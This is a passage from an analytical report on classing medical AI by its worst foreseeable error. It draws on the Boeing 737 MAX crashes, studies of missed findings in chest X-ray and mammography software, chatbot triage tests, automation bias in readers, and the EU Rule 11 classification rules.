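On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 wrongly read about 20 degrees higher than the right sensor. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the crew received alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings did not match. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it until the last few times. All 189 people aboard died. On 10 March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

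The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on these flights, and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, did not match Boeing's assumptions. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect the crew. The investigators also noted a 2002 study by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and industry, which had found no available method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

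Boeing had assumed that pilots would diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in about four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds and found the condition "catastrophic", according to CBS News, which cited a congressional report. The result appeared in six internal reports, but Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers, and the rules didn't require it to.

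Some people blamed the airlines or their crews. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff, acknowledges concerns about maintenance at both airlines but notes that both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. The Lion Air crew on the aircraft's previous flight regained control despite the same fault, with help from a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit and recognised the problem. Their captain did not record the use of the cutout switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not learn what had saved the flight.

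An alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors was meant to be standard on the aircraft, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. Business Jet Traveler reported that House investigators found the alert did not work on about 80% of the fleet. It is uncertain whether the alert would have saved either flight, since the crews already had more warnings than they could sort out. Still, an analyst could record a failure as one that triggers a warning when most of the products in service would give none.

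The FAA (2020) required changes before the aircraft could fly again. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and stops while the pilots still have enough control to fly. The agency also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Applying that rule, Boeing and the FAA found another failure that needed a timely response from the pilots. They rated it extremely remote, but Boeing still added a monitor to detect and stop it.

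### What the case means for oversight credit

Boeing's untested assumption about pilots lowered the hazard grade, which determined how much the company had to prove about MCAS. A catastrophic grade would have brought much stricter requirements, including one that no single failure could cause the accident. A design that relied on one sensor would have had trouble meeting them, and the added scrutiny might have exposed the assumption.

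The same can happen when a provider writes that "a clinician reviews every result". The assessor should therefore rate the severity as if nobody intervenes, and credit the review only after a planted-error test of the kind Srivastava recommends.

The MAX case suggests that such a test has to reproduce the whole failure as users would experience it. For the ambulance tool, that means a busy shift with several patients waiting, one wrong score among many right ones, and dispatchers who don't know which case the testers planted. Testers should also report how long people took to catch the error, including the slowest. One expert catching it in a quiet room is little evidence that dispatchers would, since even Boeing's test pilot took more than twice the assumed time.

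The comparison between pilots and radiologists has limits. The MAX crews had minutes at most, while a radiologist can look at a film again or ask a colleague. But an unwanted MCAS activation moved a wheel beside the pilots and pulled on the controls. A wrong "normal" gives the radiologist no such signal, so they may have no reason to use the extra time, and automation bias makes a second look less likely.

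Aviation authorities have since tried to base these assumptions on better evidence. A US law passed after the crashes refers to "realistic assumptions" about the time pilots need to respond, and the FAA (2021) described a project to review research on pilot response times. In December 2024 GAMA, a manufacturers' association, published a method for predicting crew errors and assessing their severity, which is listed on its *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* page. Providers of medical AI could use a similar method before claiming that a person will catch the system's mistakes.

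### The objection that everything could kill someone

Almost any system could lead to a death in some scenario, so classifying by severity alone would put a spam filter in the same class as a heart pump. The filter could send a hospital's message about an urgent test result to the junk folder. If the patient never sees it and nobody at the hospital phones, the patient could die of a treatable cancer.

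Manufacturers made this complaint about IEC 62304. In a question that Team-NB published, one manufacturer wrote that auditors put most diagnostic software in class C because the standard counted injuries that software caused "indirectly", and one can always find a very improbable scenario. It also found class A almost unattainable because nobody can prove that a slight delay in treatment will never hurt anyone.

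When too many systems are put in the top class, inspectors spend time on spam filters that they could have spent on software for reading scans, and small companies may drop useful products rather than pay for a review. A class that contains nearly everything also doesn't help a hospital decide what to worry about.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when an outcome provokes strong feelings, people attend to how bad it is and largely ignore how likely it is. He draws on an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, in which the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the same chances applied to losing $20, the typical amounts were $1 and $18, much closer to the actual odds. An assessor who asks only "could this kill someone?" risks the same mistake, because the answer is yes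 whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a billion.

Sunstein also argues that precautions carry risks of their own. If a strict class keeps the ambulance tool off the market, dispatchers still have to choose between patients and may choose worse without it. The comparison should therefore include the worst case of not having the system.

But in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein allows that guarding against the worst outcome can make sense when it would be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, provided the precaution is not too burdensome. For new software, assigning that probability is often close to impossible. A high class usually means more checking rather than a ban, so choosing one by mistake tends to add expense and delay, whereas a class that is too low can leave a fatal error in place for years without anyone looking for it.

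This is a good reason to start from severity, but the assessor still needs a way to exclude the spam filter's fatal scenario.

### Four ways to end the chain

With a **likelihood floor**, the assessor ignores any chain less likely than some threshold. This is the most direct answer to Sunstein's point, and it works well where engineers have long records of failures. For a new AI system, the estimate usually comes from the provider, who benefits from a low one. Silent failures also generate few reports, so they look rarer than they are.

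A likelihood floor should apply to the chance that an error happens to anyone the system serves over its life, rather than to each user's chance. If a chatbot gives dangerously false reassurance once in a million conversations, the risk to each user is negligible, but at ten million conversations a day the error happens about ten times a day. The spam filter's fatal scenario may well happen to somebody too, so a likelihood floor alone will not rule it out.

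Another way to decide where to stop is to count only harm that follows closely from the output. IEC's original definition of serious injury covered harm caused "directly or indirectly", but *Amendment 1* (2015) moved away from counting distant harm by deleting those words. The amendment also added what IEC called a risk-based approach to classification. A speaker in a Jama Software webinar said the classification changes were meant to help manufacturers who kept ending up in class C.

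A short limit on the chain of events favours systems whose dangerous error is an omission, because omissions always cause harm indirectly. The manufacturer who complained to Team-NB gave the example of a patient who dies because a monitor's alarm fails and no staff come. If the assessor ends the chain at the first human decision, nearly all decision support would be classed as harmless. Even the flipped image that leads to the wrong amputation would not count, although every step in that chain is easy to foresee.

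The assessor can end a chain where an independent safeguard reliably stops the error. Under the 2006 edition of IEC 62304, only hardware could lower the software's class, and only by one step. A motor that physically cannot turn fast enough to hurt anyone would qualify. The current edition accepts other measures outside the software, including a second program on its own hardware that checks the first. A checking component within the same software system does not lower the class.

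Safeguards often fail together. If two programs each miss 5% of tumours and their misses are unrelated, they both miss only 0.25%. But if both were trained on similar films and tend to miss the same faint tumours, they could both miss close to 5%. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also produced confusing alerts that made it harder for the crew to respond. An assessor should ask what data, sensors and suppliers the system shares with its safeguard before multiplying their failure probabilities.

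A safeguard can also break without anyone noticing. *Threat Assessment and Risk Analysis (TARA) for Interoperable Medical Devices* notes that the standard IEC 60601-1 requires medical devices to withstand a first failure without significant risk.

That protection lasts only while the safeguard works. If the safeguard failed last month and nobody noticed, it won't stop the system's next error. The average probability that the safeguard is in this undetected failed state is λT/2.

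The last option is to end the chain at a person who is supposed to catch the error. The treatment of this option under IEC 62304 has changed. In 2013, Team-NB said that a doctor's review could not lower the software's class because a doctor is not a hardware control. The Johner Institute's guide to the current edition lists a user who checks the values among the external measures that can lower it. The manufacturer must show that the check works, usually by testing it with users.

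Giving credit for oversight without that test repeats Boeing's assumption. Even with the test, the credit should cover only errors that the person has the information to notice. Even a skilled radiologist can catch a wrong "normal" only by seeing the films that were not flagged. In Europe, Rule 11 for medical software and the draft guidelines for the AI Act set their own limits on how far to follow these chains.

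None of the four limits works well alone. Asking whether each step after the error ordinarily happens in that setting is a better guide to whether a chain of events is foreseeable than counting the steps. With the mole app, a user trusts a wrong "no change" result, puts off seeing a doctor, and the melanoma keeps growing. Each of these steps is ordinary, so the chain counts as foreseeable and the severity is death.

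More has to go wrong in the spam filter's chain, which happens only if the hospital sends an urgent result by email alone and nobody follows up when the patient doesn't reply. If hospitals normally phone or write as well, the assessor can drop the chain and record that as the reason. But if a company sells the same filter to a clinic that delivers all its results by email and doesn't check whether patients have read them, one misfiled message is enough, and the filter needs a higher class.

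## Counting the cases that a system wrongly passes

Once a hazard analysis has identified wrongly passing a case as a system's worst foreseeable error, the assessor needs to know how often the system makes that error. A provider may report the negative predictive value, which is the share of the system's passes that are correct. When serious findings are rare, this value can be high even if the system misses many of them. For example, 99.8% of the X-rays that a program reports as normal may really be normal even though the program misses many serious findings, and a program that misses hardly any may score only slightly higher.

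### Why a high negative predictive value proves little

Suppose a program sorts 100,000 chest X-rays, of which 1,000 (1%) show a critical finding such as a collapsed lung and 99,000 are clear. Its specificity, the share of clear X-rays that it passes, is 60%, so it passes 59,400 clear X-rays. The number of critical X-rays it wrongly passes depends on its sensitivity, the share of critical X-rays that it flags.

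| Sensitivity | Critical findings missed | Films passed | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 59,410 | 99.98% |
| 90% | 100 | 59,500 | 99.83% |
| 50% | 500 | 59,900 | 99.17% |
| 40% | 600 | 60,000 | 99.00% |

At 90% sensitivity the program misses ten times as many patients as at 99%, but the negative predictive value falls by only 0.15 percentage points. The last row describes a program that ignores the films and passes 60% of them at random. 99% of its passes are still correct, because 99% of the films are clear.

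With *p* as the share of films that show a critical finding, the formula is:

negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − p) / [specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p]

Sensitivity appears only in the last term, which is multiplied by *p*. When *p* is small, even a poor sensitivity barely changes the result.

A real system can have a high negative predictive value and still miss many cases. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied 45,602 women screened by the UK's National Health Service. When AI replaced the second of two human readers, the negative predictive value was 99.2%, but the readers and the AI together had detected only 49.2% of the cancers that came to light over 39 months.

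Negative predictive value, the share of films passed as normal that really are normal, also depends on how common abnormal films are among the patients. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of software that sorts normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. In a Danish hospital study, the software missed 10 of 1,100 abnormal films, a sensitivity of 99.1%. At visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates, by the reviewers' calculation, another program missed 749 of 19,632, a sensitivity of 96.2%. The Danish program caught a larger share of the abnormal films, but its negative predictive value works out at about 92%, against 99.9% for the other, because most of the Danish patients had abnormal films and most of the visa applicants did not.

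An assessor should ask how many cases in the test the system should have flagged, how many of those it passed, and how common such cases are where the system will run.

### Misses that nobody looks for

To count the misses, someone has to check whether the system was right about the cases it passed. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes verification bias, which arises when researchers give the definitive test only to patients whom the system flagged. This bias makes the measured sensitivity too high.

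In the example above, the program with 90% sensitivity flags 900 critical findings and misses 100. If the hospital follows up only the flagged films, it will record 900 findings detected and none missed, a sensitivity of 100%. If ten of the missed patients later return and somebody connects their illness to the earlier film, the figure becomes 900 out of 910, or 98.9%. The hospital would have to trace all 100 missed patients to calculate the true figure of 90%.

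Doctors faced this problem before AI. They recommend a prostate biopsy only when a man's blood test for prostate-specific antigen is above some level, so they know little about how many men below that level have cancer. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses this example, and its simulations show that the usual corrections for this bias work poorly when there are few false negatives. Any good detector produces few false negatives, so the correction has to extrapolate from a small number of cases. Studies of AI have the same weakness. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* found that verification bias was the most common bias in research on thyroid lumps, because laboratories could usually confirm the diagnosis only for lumps that surgeons had removed.

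The number of missed cases a study counts also depends on the length of its follow-up. If Warren and colleagues had counted only the 352 cancers found at the original screening, the sensitivity with AI would have been 92.3%. They also counted cancers that appeared before or at the next screening, three years later, which raised the total to 723 and lowered the sensitivity to 49.2%. Some of those later cancers may not have been visible on the first mammogram, so the lower figure may include misses that no reader could have avoided. But two human readers scored 48.0% by the same measure, so the two arrangements can still be usefully compared.

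Software that reports films without a radiologist makes this harder. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that hospitals usually check quality by auditing disagreements between readers. When no radiologist reads the normal films, there are no disagreements to audit. (UK rules currently require a human to sign off each report, so hospitals there cannot yet use such software autonomously.)

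### Software that clears chest X-rays

Vasilev and colleagues calculated a pooled sensitivity of 97.8% across the 11 studies and concluded that the technology is ready for clinical practice, but the evidence is weaker than that conclusion implies. They rated five of the studies as having a high risk of bias, and only two tested the software on films as they arrived. One of those two, a Russian study also led by Vasilev, covered 575,549 films and found 290 misses and no false alarms, which would be remarkable for any diagnostic test.

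The reviewers also had to reconstruct the counts for most of the studies from published percentages, and some of the results look doubtful. They list a Dutch program as sorting 53% of films by itself, but the Dutch study, *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, reports that only 29% of the films were normal and that workload fell by 15%. For an Indian system they calculated a sensitivity of 66.7%, whereas Subramanian and Jaikumar (2025), in *Autonomous AI for Multi-Pathology Detection in Chest X-Rays*, reported over 95%, perhaps for a different task. So few films in that data were abnormal that the negative predictive value would be at least 99.9% with either sensitivity, so it cannot show which figure is correct.

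In a 2024 Danish study of nearly 2,000 chest X-rays, led by the radiologist Louis Plesner, the work saved and the number of misses both depended on the threshold at which the software held a film back. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*, the software could pass 24.5% of the normal films if set to miss 0.1% of the abnormal ones, 47.1% if set to miss 1%, and 52.7% if set to miss 2%. Going from the first setting to the last roughly doubles the work saved and multiplies the misses by twenty. A provider that advertises the work saved at one setting and the sensitivity at another is claiming a combination that no single setting achieves.

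Radiologists' ordinary reports on the same films had a sensitivity of 87.2%. Plesner told the Radiological Society of North America that software could have reported more than 20% of all the X-rays with fewer clinically relevant errors than current practice. He also said researchers should test the method on incoming patients before hospitals adopt it widely.

These counts depend on what "normal" means. Nash and colleagues found no agreed definition, and some studies count old scars and minor variations as normal while others do not. They add that some patients, such as a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, may still need a CT scan after a normal film.

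### Breast screening and the cancers found between screens

Breast screening offers better evidence about misses because researchers can count interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists, depending on the estimated risk, and marked suspicious areas.

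The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. It did rule out an increase of 20% or more, the trial's preset limit. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, reports other results from the trial. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. That is 1.4 more cancers detected per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, which appear between screens. Some of the extra cancers may have been ones that would have surfaced later or never caused trouble. Finding such cancers also raises sensitivity, so interval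 cancers are the better measure of harm avoided. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

The MASAI trial is strong evidence that software can identify which mammograms need a second radiologist. But at least one radiologist looked at every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show what happens when software passes cases that nobody reads. The maker of a product like ChestLink would need its own evidence about such cases.

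### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice to the public, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 case descriptions, each in 16 variants. The variants differed in the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. The researchers prompted it to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

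Of 64 responses to clear emergencies, 33 (52%) recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of getting immediate care. This is under-triage, advice less urgent than the case requires. All 64 responses came from four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Some of the asthma answers called the patient's raised carbon dioxide an early warning sign but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the researchers found no under-triage.

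The study also included a description of a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the description gave only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it added normal laboratory results.

There is dispute over how much the 52% reflects the test rather than the product. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six other models on the same 60 cases in several formats. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the four emergency descriptions 17% of the time. When a patient-style message replaced that prompt, the rate was 50% if the models could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with one letter.

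In the free-text answers, every miss was advice to see a doctor soon, typically the same day, and many included instructions to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading came back high. In real use, the patient would reply with the reading and the advice might change. The physician who reviewed the answers also doubted that the asthma case was a clear emergency. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in their region, but its published answers under-triaged only one of the four basic versions of the cases.

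The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies among its users. But to classify a system by its worst foreseeable error, assessors need to know only whether it can foreseeably advise a person in danger to wait, not how often it does so. Such answers appeared in both studies.

Under-triage rates vary widely across studies of other chatbots and triage tools. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which tested chatbots on breathing problems, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged high-risk cases in 8% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%, with 50 responses each. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found rates from 2% to 17.2%, but the lowest came from a study that may have used a stricter definition of under-triage.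 An assessor has to check how each study defines under-triage before comparing these figures.

Asking a chatbot how confident it is does not help much in finding the cases it wrongly passes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and gave a high confidence rating every time. A rule that sends low-confidence answers to a nurse would have caught none of them.

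### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis warning tool from the records company Epic before anyone outside the company had evaluated it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent evaluation in 2021 covered 38,455 hospital stays. According to Sánchez, the tool detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Those figures imply that about 95% of the stays it did not flag were free of sepsis. Staff had not noticed the problem because they saw alerts one patient at a time and could not judge the tool's performance across the hospital.

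The evaluation also reported an area under the curve of 0.63, which is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled results covering 922,754 patients and found an area of 0.65. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

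Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital system can tune to its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it outperformed the original at every site. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still had the original.

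For their comparison, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the tool detected 60% of sepsis cases. It missed the other 40%, but the negative predictive value was still between 97% and 99%. The study excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because the tool gives no usable score in that time without a blood count. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and counting them as undetected lowers the sensitivity to between 42% and 54%. Doctors may well recognise many of them without the tool, but a hospital that relies on it should know about this gap.

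### What readers do when the AI wrongly reports "normal"

A provider may ask for oversight credit, arguing that a clinician will catch the system's misses. Several experiments have measured how often clinicians do.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to read 90 chest X-rays, first alone and then, in later sessions, with results they believed came from an AI program. The researchers had chosen the results themselves and labelled four films with lung cancer as normal. Reading alone, the radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers. When they saw the false "normal" results, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%. The rate was lowest when the supposed AI drew boxes around suspicious areas on the films it called abnormal, perhaps because this left readers more attention for the rest. The percentages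 are rough because the analysis included only five radiologists and four such films.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten NHS mammogram readers with and without a commercial AI product. On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eyes also settled on points in these images slightly less often when they used AI. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors and, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, advised caution in interpreting the results.

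Bernstein and colleagues also cite an older mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues that had a similar result. The table uses the rates from each experiment to show how many of 100 cases wrongly passed by the AI would still be missed after a person read them.

| Experiment | Reader works without the AI | Reader sees the AI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues, lung cancer | 3 | 21 to 33 |
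| Taib and colleagues, breast cancer | 29 | 61 |
| Alberdi and colleagues, breast cancer | 54 | 79 |

People who give credit for human oversight usually assume something like the first column. If the software misses 10% of cancers and a reader alone misses 29%, multiplying the two suggests that only 2.9% will get past both. But Taib and colleagues measured a higher miss rate when readers could see the AI's result, and at that rate 6.1% would get past both. The reader still prevents some of the harm, but much less than the 2.9% figure implies.

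Experience and training don't seem to remove the effect. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists received suggested ratings for mammograms, some deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists, and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. In another experiment, all 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, but those who received wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately. Sánchez treats these results as early signals because the experiments were small and had no consequences for patients.

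Improving the software also makes its remaining errors harder for a reviewer to find. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss more true cases as those cases become rarer. In the worked example, one in 595 films passed by the 90% program contains a critical finding, compared with one in 5,941 for the 99% program.

Reviewers can also overrule an AI that is right. In the study by Warren and colleagues, pairs of readers arbitrated cases, mainly those where the AI and the first reader disagreed. Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared between screens. After arbitration, only 8.8% of them remained flagged. The pairs had some reason to doubt the AI, since it had marked the wrong place in many of these cases. Arbitration also removed many false alarms.

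Radiologists can still do better overall with AI. RSNA (2025) reported a study in which AI improved their accuracy at detecting breast cancer, and MASAI is consistent with this. Readers can improve on average because the AI helps with the many cancers it marks, even if they do worse on the few it misses. Oversight credit depends on the missed cancers, so an assessor should ask for the reviewers' results on those cases.

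Having people read each case before they see the AI's result can also reduce the problem. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score could send the case to a consensus meeting even if neither had flagged it. A wrong "normal" from the AI therefore cannot influence the two readers or remove a case from their review.

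### From missed cases to harm

A miss rate treats a missed collapsed lung and a missed old scar as equal. To estimate harm, the assessor sorts the misses by severity, gives each grade a weight, and allows for misses that somebody corrects in time:

expected harm = number of true cases × sum over grades of (share missed × chance that nobody corrects the miss in time × weight)

Plesner's 2024 study allows a worked comparison because it graded misses by severity. Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads* reports that a radiologist who could not see the AI's output graded each miss as critical, clinically significant or clinically insignificant. When the software was set to about the same sensitivity as the radiologists' reports, 87.2%, the software and the reports each missed about 128 of every 1,000 abnormal films. The rates for critical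 and clinically significant misses come from HCPLive, and the remaining misses are clinically insignificant. The weights of 100, 10 and 1 are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that nobody corrects a miss.

| Per 1,000 abnormal films | Weight | AI | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical misses | 100 | 22 | 11 |
| Clinically significant misses | 10 | 41 | 36 |
| Clinically insignificant misses | 1 | 65 | 81 |
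| Weighted harm | | 2,675 | 1,541 |

The AI and the radiologists' reports have the same sensitivity, but the AI's misses do about 74% more harm. That figure depends on the weights, but the AI does worse with any weights that rise with severity. Plesner suggested that radiologists consider the patient's circumstances and the AI does not, and concluded that software needs a higher sensitivity than radiologists to be as safe. Above a sensitivity of 95.4%, the AI had fewer critical misses than the reports.

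A miss rate also means little without the rate for existing practice. In breast screening, standard reading by two radiologists reached a sensitivity of 73.8% in MASAI and about 70% to 72% in German screening between 2011 and 2016, so a sensitivity of 80% would be higher than existing practice even though it may sound unacceptable. For the Swedish ambulance tool, the comparison is how often nurses and dispatchers leave the sickest patient waiting when they choose without it.

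The comparison has to cover the whole workflow, because comparing the software with a radiologist can mislead. Suppose radiologists who read all 100,000 films in the earlier example catch 95% of the 1,000 critical findings and miss 50. Adding a program with 99% sensitivity can increase the number missed, because the program only removes films and the radiologists still read the rest. The program misses 10 findings, and if the radiologists miss 5% of the other 990, the total is about 60. At best, the radiologists would have missed the same 10 anyway, and the total stays at 50. It falls below 50 only if they read the remaining films better than before.

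They may do so if they have more time for each film, and the hospital can measure whether they do. The count for existing practice should also include findings that come too late. Nash and colleagues report that an estimated 330,000 X-rays in the UK were waiting more than 30 days for a report. A cancer on one of those films is not recorded as a miss in the radiologists' statistics, but the patient has gone a month without treatment. Software that clears the normal films could shorten that wait, which may justify a few more misses. A shorter wait doesn't justify a lower risk class, because a missed cancer is still just as severe.

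## Classing medical software in the EU and the United States

In the EU, Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation classes medical software by how badly a decision based on its output could hurt someone. The rule does not mention miss rates. Software that clears normal chest X-rays could end up in almost any class from IIa to III, depending on which EU rules apply and how the assessor reads them. In the United States, the FDA sets the class mainly by the type of device and its intended use, and considers possible failures when it decides how much software documentation the maker must submit.

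### Rule 11 clause by clause

Rule 11 applies only to software that counts as a medical device, which depends on the maker's stated purpose. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the EU member states, says in its non-binding *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025) that the risk of harm to patients, including from a malfunction, does not affect whether software qualifies. A mole diary with no medical purpose therefore stays outside Rule 11, even if wrongly reporting "no change" could lead to a user's death.

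The rule's main clause covers software whose maker intends it to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment. MDCG considers this wording broad enough to cover nearly all medical device software. Such software is in class IIa by default, in class IIb if the decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health.

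Because this clause refers to the impact of decisions and does not mention errors, a literal reading would put software in class IIb for correctly sending a patient to surgery. MDCG instead applies what is in effect a test of the worst foreseeable error: the higher classes apply where decisions based on incorrect information from the software are "reasonably likely" to have an impact that may cause such harm.

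On this reading, the assessor assumes the error will occur and considers only how likely it is to lead to harm. A maker therefore cannot get a lower class by showing that its software detects 99% of tumours, but it can argue that a wrong answer would rarely hurt anyone, for example because every patient has a second test. MDCG gives no figure for "reasonably likely", so two assessors could consider the same chain of events and disagree about the class.

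A wrong "normal" result counts as incorrect information, and MDCG's examples of medical devices include detection systems that may rule out a condition as well as suggest one. A missing alert fits less well because the software gives no information that could be incorrect. The monitoring clause covers some of these failures instead. It puts software that monitors physiological processes in class IIa, or in class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.

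The monitoring clause places software in class IIb at most. Software intended only to monitor a patient's heart in intensive care therefore stays in class IIb, although the patient could die if it fails to raise an alarm. Software that reads brain scans to guide treatment for acute stroke is in class III. MDCG explains that the clause keeps software in the same class as equivalent hardware monitors. This makes the rules consistent across products, but the limit does not depend on how much harm a missed alarm would cause.

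All other software is in class I. One of MDCG's examples is an app that helps people conceive by showing a red light on fertile days and a green light on infertile ones. Software for contraception is in class IIb under a separate rule. Both products could run the same calculation and wrongly show a green light on a fertile day. A couple trying to conceive would miss a chance that month, while a couple avoiding pregnancy could have an unwanted one. The different classes make sense if people use each app as its maker intends, but some users of the conception app will foreseeably rely on its green light as contraception, and its class does not reflect that use.

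### The grid behind the rule

MDCG's guidance includes a grid to help makers apply Rule 11. It comes from IMDRF's 2014 framework, known as N12. The rows describe the patient's situation, and the columns describe how much the software's output contributes to a decision.

| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
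| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

MDCG offers the grid for illustration only, and the grid can give a lower class than the text of Rule 11. One of MDCG's examples is software that ranks chemotherapy options for patients with a BRCA gene mutation. Cancer is a critical condition, but the software only informs the doctor's choice, so MDCG puts it in class IIa. Under the text of the rule, an assessor could argue for class III because a patient given the wrong treatment might die. The lower class assumes that the doctor would notice a bad ranking, which amounts to oversight credit. MDCG does not require evidence that doctors do notice.

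The distinction between driving and informing clinical management is particularly hard to apply to systems that report cases as normal. Under the N12 definitions, software drives clinical management if it aids diagnosis or treatment, triages patients or identifies early signs of disease. It only informs clinical management if its output will not trigger an immediate or near-term action. A "normal" report is not meant to trigger action, so a maker could argue that the software belongs in the lowest column. The assessor should reply that deciding to do nothing is also a clinical decision, and that a patient with a missed tumour is sent home because of it.

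The Swedish ambulance tool is easier to place in a column because it triages patients, but its row is uncertain. A nurse has already judged every patient to be low priority, which suggests a non-serious situation and class IIa. But the worst error involves a patient in critical condition whom the nurse misjudged. If the assessor chooses the row for that patient, the tool moves to class IIb.

IMDRF's 2025 document on software-specific risk (N81) suits these systems better. It specifically mentions software that filters out normal findings on its own, and it counts missing information as a source of harm, so an assessor using it would have to consider what happens to the films that nobody reads. MDCG's guidance was revised in June 2025 but still uses the 2014 grid.

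### Laboratory tests and erroneous results

The EU has a separate regulation for tests on samples taken from the body, such as blood or tissue, and for the software that interprets them. It has four classes, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Several points in its Rule 3, which covers class C, refer directly to a wrong result:

- Point (c) covers tests for an infectious agent where there is a significant risk that an erroneous result would cause death or severe disability.
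- Points (e), (g) and (j) cover tests for infection or immune status, disease staging, and levels of medicines or other substances. They apply where an erroneous result could lead to a decision about the patient's care that puts a life in danger.
- Point (m) covers screening newborn babies for congenital disorders where failure to detect and treat the disorder could lead to a life-threatening situation or severe disability.

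These provisions come closer than Rule 11 to classification by worst foreseeable error. Point (m) even names the dangerous error, a failure to detect.

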